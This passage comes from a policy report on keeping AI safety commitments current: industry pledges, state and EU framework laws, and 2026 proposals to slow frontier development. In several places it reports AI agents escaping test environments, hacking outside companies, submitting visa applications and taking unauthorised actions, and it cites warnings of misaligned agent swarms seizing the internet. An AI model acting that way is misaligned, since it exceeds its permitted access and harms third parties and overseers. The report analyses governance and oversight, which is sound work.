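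The best evidence that competition influences the frameworks is what the companies have written. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all let rivals' conduct affect their safety decisions, and each has explained or expanded this in a revision since April 2025. Competition therefore shapes some of the rules, but this evidence doesn't show how many of the 230 loosened commitments are due to it. Most of those commitments concern matters such as governance, testing methods and disclosure, where companies rarely mention a rival.

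More complete records would help separate the causes. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. If developers also gave a reason for each change, outsiders could test that reason. For example, a company that says a safeguard did not work should have results to show, and one that cites a rival should be able to name the rival's release.

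## Joint pledges and the Frontier Model Forum

A developer that keeps a costly safeguard after its rivals drop theirs is at a disadvantage. A rule they all adopt can remove this problem, as a trap limit does in a Maine lobster zone, where it binds every licence holder. The licence holders can also vote to change their limit, but a joint pledge with no such procedure stays the same while the companies' models improve.

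### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. attack their own models to find dangerous abilities and flaws, and have outsiders do the same;
2. share information about risks with governments and one another, and set up or join a forum for shared safety standards;
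3. protect the weights of unreleased models;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
6. report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests;
7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. use AI to help solve society's greatest challenges, and help people understand it.

The White House changed the scope of these commitments between the first two rounds, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The July commitments covered models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, while the September ones covered models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced model. Neither threshold works well for long. Almost any new model in 2026 is more powerful than GPT-4, so the July threshold no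 longer separates dangerous models from the rest. The September threshold covers a small company's next model even if it is years behind the frontier, but it may miss a dangerous model that a leading developer releases as a cheaper version of its best one.

The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The pledge included no procedure for revising the text before then, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance.

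To check whether companies had kept the commitments, Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether a company had cybersecurity measures for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could reach the weights. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

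The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had at least fifteen months to act, so the extra two months are unlikely to explain the gap.

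Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta and NVIDIA. The best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each earned two of the three points. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but only 17% matches these individual scores.) Only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

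A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to disclose what they did, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. Some of the companies that scored zero on model weights also mostly do not develop their own models.

In other places the scoring was generous. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies had no models that produce either, and many of those companies received the points automatically. All sixteen companies got the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which companies selling models would do anyway. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step when a commitment was vague. The scores are therefore better evidence of what companies disclose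 than of how safely they behave, and they cannot show whether the pledge changed the companies' behavior.

The study also came late, appearing in August 2025, 25 months after the first companies signed. At the sixfold yearly pace Ho and colleagues estimated, training methods would have improved about fortyfold in that time. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they have done about each part of a pledge six months after making it.

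### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, were narrower and came with a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. In this framework, the company would set its own thresholds at which the risk from a model becomes intolerable and explain how it would keep the risk below them. If it could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

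Nine of the sixteen met the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before they went to Seoul. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs only in the month of the Paris summit, which suggests the deadline made a difference. xAI had only a draft by then and finished its framework six months late, in August. The other six original signatories were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu. None of these six is among the twelve companies whose frameworks researchers have compared. The twelve do include Magic and NVIDIA, which joined the pledge later.

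Because the science was still developing, the signatories agreed that a company could change its approach as long as it told the public and gave its reasons. Zhu's count of silent revisions suggests that they have kept that promise only in part.

This provision covers each company's own framework. Nobody is responsible for revising the pledge itself or for judging whether a revised framework still satisfies it. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic gave up its promise that, whatever its rivals did, it would not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. This raises a fair question about whether it is still keeping the promise it made in Seoul. Anthropic can answer that it decides which risks are intolerable, and no outside body has the authority to overrule it.

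The pledge also set no deadline for updating a framework, so a company that published one in February 2025 had met the only deadline. Five of the twelve companies were still using their first version well into 2026.

### The Frontier Model Forum

An industry association could keep such pledges up to date. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit for the safe development of advanced AI. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. xAI and NVIDIA had still not joined by the end of that year.

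The Forum has published technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, partly to help companies meet pledges like the one from Seoul. In March 2025 its members also agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The agreement came twenty months after the Forum was founded. In that time Anthropic went from Claude 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and at the sixfold annual pace, training methods would have improved about twentyfold. Competition law limits what information rivals can share, which may explain some of the delay.

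Sharing information could shorten recognition lag more than better wording in a pledge. If one developer finds that a model has escaped its test environment, it can tell the others that day, and they can check their own systems without waiting for a public announcement. This depends on members being willing to admit problems to their competitors. Wang and colleagues found public evidence that nine of the sixteen White House signatories shared information with other companies.

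Forum members averaged 74% in that study, compared with 41% for the other signatories. The scoring accounts for up to about 3 percentage points of this gap, because companies earned one of the 30 points largely by belonging to the Forum. A more likely explanation for most of it is that the companies with the most safety staff and public attention were also the ones that set up or joined the Forum. Companies do not always join for such reasons, as Responsible Care's dirtier members showed. Comparing companies' scores before and after they joined would be better evidence of the Forum's effect, but the study has scores for only one date.

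The Forum's founders limited membership to companies that build frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety, so the Forum has some grounds for turning a company away. But it has no power to halt a training run or block a release. A company that left would stop receiving warnings from the others but could keep building models. If the Forum expelled a careless member, the others would also stop hearing about that company's problems, which might be the ones they most needed to know about.

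### The White House Accord of 2026

The most recent American pledge took about a week to agree on. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about it at a state dinner in September 2026. He circulated a draft, and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang helped gather support for it, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (2026). On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but their companies did not sign.

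The text fills one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
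3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

These layers specify who should check a company's safeguards, and they include no capability threshold and no point at which a company must stop. This helps them keep pace, since a requirement to have an auditor applies equally to next year's models, while a list of dangerous abilities may need rewriting. But a company could set itself undemanding controls and pass every check, much as a chemical company could get its management system certified under Responsible Care and pollute as before. An AI auditor who tests whether the controls work would be examining something closer to the hazard, but without a common standard each company and its auditor have to decide what "working"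 means.

The promise about hacking followed a series of incidents in which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI models had reached beyond their test environments. The companies added it to their joint rules within months, a short recognition lag compared with those in fisheries or the chemical industry. OpenAI itself was slower to recognize the problem, or at least to respond to it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A board committee allows such warnings to bypass executives, but directors who also want a quick release may handle them no better.

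Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but he announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. Outside testing, for instance, was part of the first White House commitment in 2023. This helps to explain how rivals who disagree about how fast to develop AI settled on a text in a week, since companies can more easily agree to rules that require little new of them.

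Critics objected that the accord lacked force. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has called for slower development, described the accord as a start.

### The task force and its dates

Unlike the earlier pledges, the accord has a government body attached to it. The administration's AI task force adopted a charter on October 15 that gave it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. The Next Web's *Trump’s AI task force starts work* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system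 through which developers report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems to the government. After an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delays in reporting. They discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. They agreed on some at a December 3 meeting with the task force, according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting technical controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date.

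If the companies keep to these dates, they will have minimum standards four months after signing. At the sixfold annual pace, training methods improve by a factor of about 1.8 in that time. Four months would still be quick for an industry regulating itself, since Responsible Care's members took nearly two decades to complete a first round of outside certification.

But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If a company hired an auditor at the end of December, the auditor would have a month before the board committee is due to meet, so the committee's first review will probably rest mostly on what the company's own staff tell it. The White House statement, as Reuters quotes it, also doesn't specify how demanding the minimum standards must be.

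In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the new deadlines binding but adds that the consequences for a company that misses one are unknown. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary, which is the safer description while no penalty is known.

### Dumfries House and a comparison

Companies made another pledge in early December, this time in Britain. Two months earlier, King Charles had invited AI developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted ten principles. Signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. The Dumfries House Principles include human control of AI, protection of the environment, and models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse writes that it is unclear whether the principles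 are binding.

| Pledge | What companies promised | Deadline | Monitor | Way to revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Eight broad commitments | None | None | None for the pledge, though companies promised to join a forum for shared standards; it lapses once regulations cover the same issues |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A published framework, with thresholds each company chooses | February 2025 | None | None for the pledge; companies may change their own approach if they explain why |
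| White House Accord, 2026 | Four layers of control, without thresholds | None at first; dates in December 2026 and January 2027 added later | A federal task force, with no announced penalties | Regular meetings to set standards |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Ten general principles | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The more specific a promise is, the more easily outsiders can see whether a company has kept it. Anyone could see whether a company had published a framework by the Seoul deadline of February 2025. By contrast, two researchers who scored the 2023 commitments with a detailed rubric initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores. The accord's December deadlines are closer to the Seoul one, because they depend on whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. But companies can meet such deadlines with a weak framework or an undemanding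 audit. Cohere published its framework on time but scored 8% on Stelling and colleagues' criteria.

The accord's signatories agreed to keep meeting to set standards, and they have already added dates to the original text. The 2023 signatories had also promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards, but that promise did not provide for changing the pledge itself. Wang and colleagues gave all sixteen credit for joining a forum because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. What the accord's meetings can achieve depends on how the companies make decisions. In Maine's lobster zones, two-thirds of the voters can lower the trap limit for everyone. If the accord's signatories instead need unanimous agreement, any one of them can block a stricter standard. A company that dislikes a new standard can also leave, and Microsoft and Amazon never joined.

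Both White House pledges allowed for binding rules to follow. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues, and the 2026 accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Congress had not passed such rules by the end of 2026. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, told reporters after the signing that the technology's progress and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House task force's proposals, Duball reports.

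## Laws that require frameworks to be reviewed and updated

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require large AI developers to have a safety framework and keep it under review. These developers still write their own frameworks and can revise them, but in the three states they can be fined for breaking their own rules.

### What each law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have used over 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model. Such a company must publish a framework and comply with it. It must also:

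- review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate";
- publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any "material modification";
- report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

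The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 does not define "material modification," so each company has to decide whether a change counts as one.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show compliance by following a Code of Practice or by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, a signatory must keep its framework "at least state-of-the-art". Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu notes that the company must also send each update within five business days to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models.

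A signatory must reassess its framework at least every twelve months after putting a model on the market. According to the law firm Kennedys, it must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy "has been or will be materially undermined". According to another firm, BCLP, signatories must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

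The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 closely and takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. A state office will administer the law and can add reporting requirements by regulation, without waiting for the legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level.

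Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, is the only one of the three state laws to require yearly independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, an auditor will check whether a large developer has complied with the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The version the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, and requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

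| Law | Applies from | Regular review | Incident reports | What a company discloses about a revision | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Yearly | 15 days | New text and justification within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| EU, Code of Practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may be inadequate | 2 or 5 days for the incidents above | Changelog; update sent to the AI Office within five business days | 3% of yearly sales, under the AI Act |
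| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Yearly | 72 hours | New text and justification within 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Yearly, plus a yearly audit | 72 hours | New text and justification within 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Calendars and triggers

Ho and colleagues estimated that training methods improve sixfold in a year, which is the time between reviews. If a company then takes the full 30 days to publish its revision, methods will have improved about sevenfold since the previous review at that pace.

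Some developers already updated their frameworks more often than a yearly minimum requires. Anthropic published five versions of its policy in the first seven months of 2026. Microsoft cited its legal obligations when it halved the frequency of its own reviews. A legal minimum can therefore lead a company to review its framework less often than before.

A yearly review also becomes less protective when progress speeds up. If methods improved at twice the current speed, the yearly factor would be 36 instead of 6, although nobody had changed the rule. A trigger tied to progress itself avoids this. Suppose a company has to review its framework whenever training methods have improved by a factor of *k*. With a yearly improvement of *g*, the time between reviews in years is

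*T* = ln *k* / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *k* at 4, the company reviews its framework about every nine months at the sixfold pace and every four and a half months at double speed. The gap never exceeds a factor of 4. Anthropic's former fourfold trigger for testing its models worked in a similar way.

A single event can also make a framework inadequate long before the next review, as happened when Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level. SB 53 had been in force for only about eight months, so the yearly review it requires was not yet due. The EU's trigger fits such a case better, because a company that may have a Critical model, and had planned to revise its framework before that point, has reasonable grounds to doubt that its old framework is adequate.

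Triggers work only if someone notices the event and it meets the law's definition. In California, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers two other kinds of incident. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, with the threshold set at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The other is a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A model that escapes a test and hacks another company without hurting anyone may not qualify. Reporting an incident also doesn't oblige the company to revise its framework. The EU Code at least requires signatories to consider serious incidents when they assess a model's risks.

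### Complying with a weaker framework

A company can loosen its framework and still meet the American duties. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change but sets no standard for the justification. A company can therefore drop a promise to pause, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons on time. Anthropic dropped such a promise less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

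The state laws list ten topics that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the process for updating the framework. They don't require any particular threshold or safeguard. A company can be fined for breaking a commitment but not for declining to make one, which gives it a reason to make fewer and vaguer commitments.

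Companies can also separate their legal duties from their main policy. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a separate document for legal compliance. If the legal duties apply only to that document, the company can revise its main policy without triggering them. Zhu found that Anthropic's compliance document had gone through four versions by July 2026 and had an itemised changelog. But Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers could not check the changelog against them.

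The laws still make it harder to ignore a published commitment. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company might break this rule if its changelog hid a major loosening of its framework. Employees who manage catastrophic risk can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate.

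The size of the fines limits their effect. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine for one violation would be $1 million (0.01% of revenue) in California and $300 million (3%) in the EU.

The EU Code also requires frameworks to cover more. A signatory must define tiers of risk, justify how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and describe the safeguards each tier needs. It must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far, which could shorten recognition lag. If a model's risks are unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before release. Companies choose their own tiers, so they could still set weak ones. But a company that dropped an effective safeguard its rivals were using would find it hard to call its framework state-of-the-art.

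### Definitions that go out of date

All three states define a frontier model as one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup>. As models and methods change, fixed thresholds like these can cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones.

Compute thresholds cover too many models when computing power gets cheaper and developers well behind the frontier cross them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the states' threshold today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that its rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the EU's lower threshold might cover hundreds of models within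 a few years.

The thresholds miss dangerous models when better methods reduce the computing power that a given capability requires. At the sixfold pace, methods will have improved about ninefold between September 2025, when California's governor signed SB 53, and January 2027. A developer could then match a model at the original threshold with about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the new model would not count as a frontier model. Even companies that the law already covers have to apply their frameworks only to their frontier models, so a company's most dangerous model could fall outside the law if the company trained it efficiently enough.

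By January 1, 2027, and each year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that a model will be covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A threshold based on computing power meets the first two criteria fairly well, since developers can plan how much they will use. A capability threshold would track the hazard more closely, but nobody knows for certain before training what a model will be able to do.

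The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature then has to pass. New York's first report on possible updates is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. At the pace of sixfold a year, methods would improve nearly ninetyfold in the two and a half years between the enactment of Illinois's law and the state's first report.

The European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law, and the drafters urged it to do so or to consider thresholds based on capability. They also wanted regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. Methods would improve 36-fold between reviews two years apart. The drafters also worried about recognition lag at the AI Office. They wrote in 2025 that its staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier.

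### A duty to list each change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether each change strengthens or weakens it. A justification explains why a framework changed, and the EU's changelog must also explain how, but a company can satisfy both with a general statement, such as that its safeguard requirements have become "less prescriptive", without identifying which ones. The share of silent changes did not fall after California's duty took effect.

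Companies could easily meet the proposed duty with a redline, since software can produce one automatically. But a redline of a complete rewrite may contain thousands of edits and doesn't show which matter. Zhu acknowledges that companies could comply in form only, by marking every edit without flagging the important ones. A separate list of the important changes would help.

It would also help auditors. An auditor who compares a company's conduct only with its current framework will treat every weakened commitment as the new standard. A company could therefore pass its audit in Illinois each year while steadily weakening its framework. The AI Office already receives each update from signatories, so it could compare the versions without a new law.

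Heavier duties face reasonable objections. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Laws that specify safeguards may also entrench ineffective ones, which is one side of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. The recombinant DNA guidelines, for example, kept unneeded precautions in force. And if every revision adds paperwork and legal risk, a company may leave an outdated rule in place.

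These objections are stronger against requiring fixed safeguards than against requiring a list of changes. A company that has to list its changes can still revise its framework whenever it likes, and it should already know what it has changed. But a list would only make it easier to see when a company loosens its commitments, not stop it from doing so.

### Enforcement by December 2026

The first test of these laws is in Europe, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It concerns incidents in summer 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model attacked three organisations during testing. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, and the Commission asked both companies for information in October.

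*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission had only sent those requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January. Even a December opening would come about five months after OpenAI disclosed its breach, long enough for training methods to double in efficiency at the sixfold pace.

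The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. According to Stanciuc, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, though legal experts have questioned whether the law applies to such research. If it does not, the AI Act has much the same gap before release as OpenAI's framework. SB 53 does require frameworks to cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models.

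New York cannot enforce its law until January 2027, and Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028. In California, only the attorney general can sue for a fine. California's first yearly reports on safety incidents and whistleblower complaints are due by January 1, 2027, but they will contain only anonymised, combined information, so they will not show which companies were involved.

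## Slowing development so that safeguards can catch up

Rule-makers who cannot review a rule more often could keep up if the technology moved more slowly. Halving the pace of development would narrow the gap that opens between yearly reviews as much as reviewing twice a year would. It would also give developers more time to build the safeguards they have already decided on, which extra reviews cannot do. In 2026, AI companies and their employees called for slower development several times, and two of the companies tried it on a small scale.

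### The July letter and the September essay

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

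The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". But in August OpenAI paused some work, and by the start of September Anthropic had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before going back. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the letter for these pauses. The incidents are at least as likely a cause, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced his company to pause training.

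In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on September 12 for slowing AI development before the next incident. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet.

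Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI agents go wrong. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He believed that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities, and developers spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

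He proposed three steps: companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and those governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the direction.

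Anthropic committed to the first step, embedded evaluators, without waiting for others. These are outside experts, such as METR's, who have roughly the same access as an employee. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they are trained. This should shorten recognition lag, because they can see a problem as it develops instead of waiting for a Risk Report.

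Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The political communication scholar David Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. The history of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant supports his objection, since INPO's warnings changed little there until a regulator shut the plant down.

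### The proposals of November 30

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.
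5. The government can block the training or deployment of models that reach capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fifth part would turn if-then commitments into law. A developer could no longer escape one by rewriting its own framework.

Amodei suggested that the speed limit be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. During the wait, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones' abilities. Anthropic, for example, had new internal models in August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). They scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the August model had counted as significantly more capable, a 90-day wait would have kept Anthropic from using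 it for this research until November, by which time the company had built two stronger models.

OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman called the same day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Under their proposal, developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. VandeHei and Allen point out that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

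### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic voluntarily delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

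Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It began working with embedded evaluators and promised a framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027.

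Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay. The company had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The RSP did not require the delay, even after the threshold determination of November 10. The delay is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier reasoning. In February, the company argued that a careful developer who paused alone might leave the world less safe. It later said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). By November, Anthropic evidently thought that a short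 delay was worth the drawbacks even if nobody followed.

### How much time the delay gains

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the effects of these measures. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

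The estimate is so low because it assumes that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Staff keep looking for better training methods, and they can use the November internal model, which is stronger than anything the company has released. At the sixfold pace, methods improve by about 23% in six weeks, so a run that starts in January can recover some of the progress lost to the delay.

A waiting period does more because it recurs with every new model and withholds the tool that speeds up research. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, the model predicts that this would delay AI that can do all AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, the predicted delays are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.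 These longer delays assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous.

All of these figures are medians from a model of something that has never happened, and Lifland says those for the longer wait are highly uncertain. The ranking is easier to trust than the numbers because it depends mainly on whether research continues at full strength during a delay.

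The model also measures only how long dangerous capabilities take to arrive, not how people use that time. If 100 employees spend just the six weeks on safety, they add more than eleven person-years of work. That could matter even if the capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But six weeks is still far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

### Choosing a measure of pace

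Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure that pace, and the obvious measure, the computing power used to train a model, has become a poor guide. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. That is below the threshold California, New York and Illinois use to define a frontier model. Better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability, and Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in any one training run.

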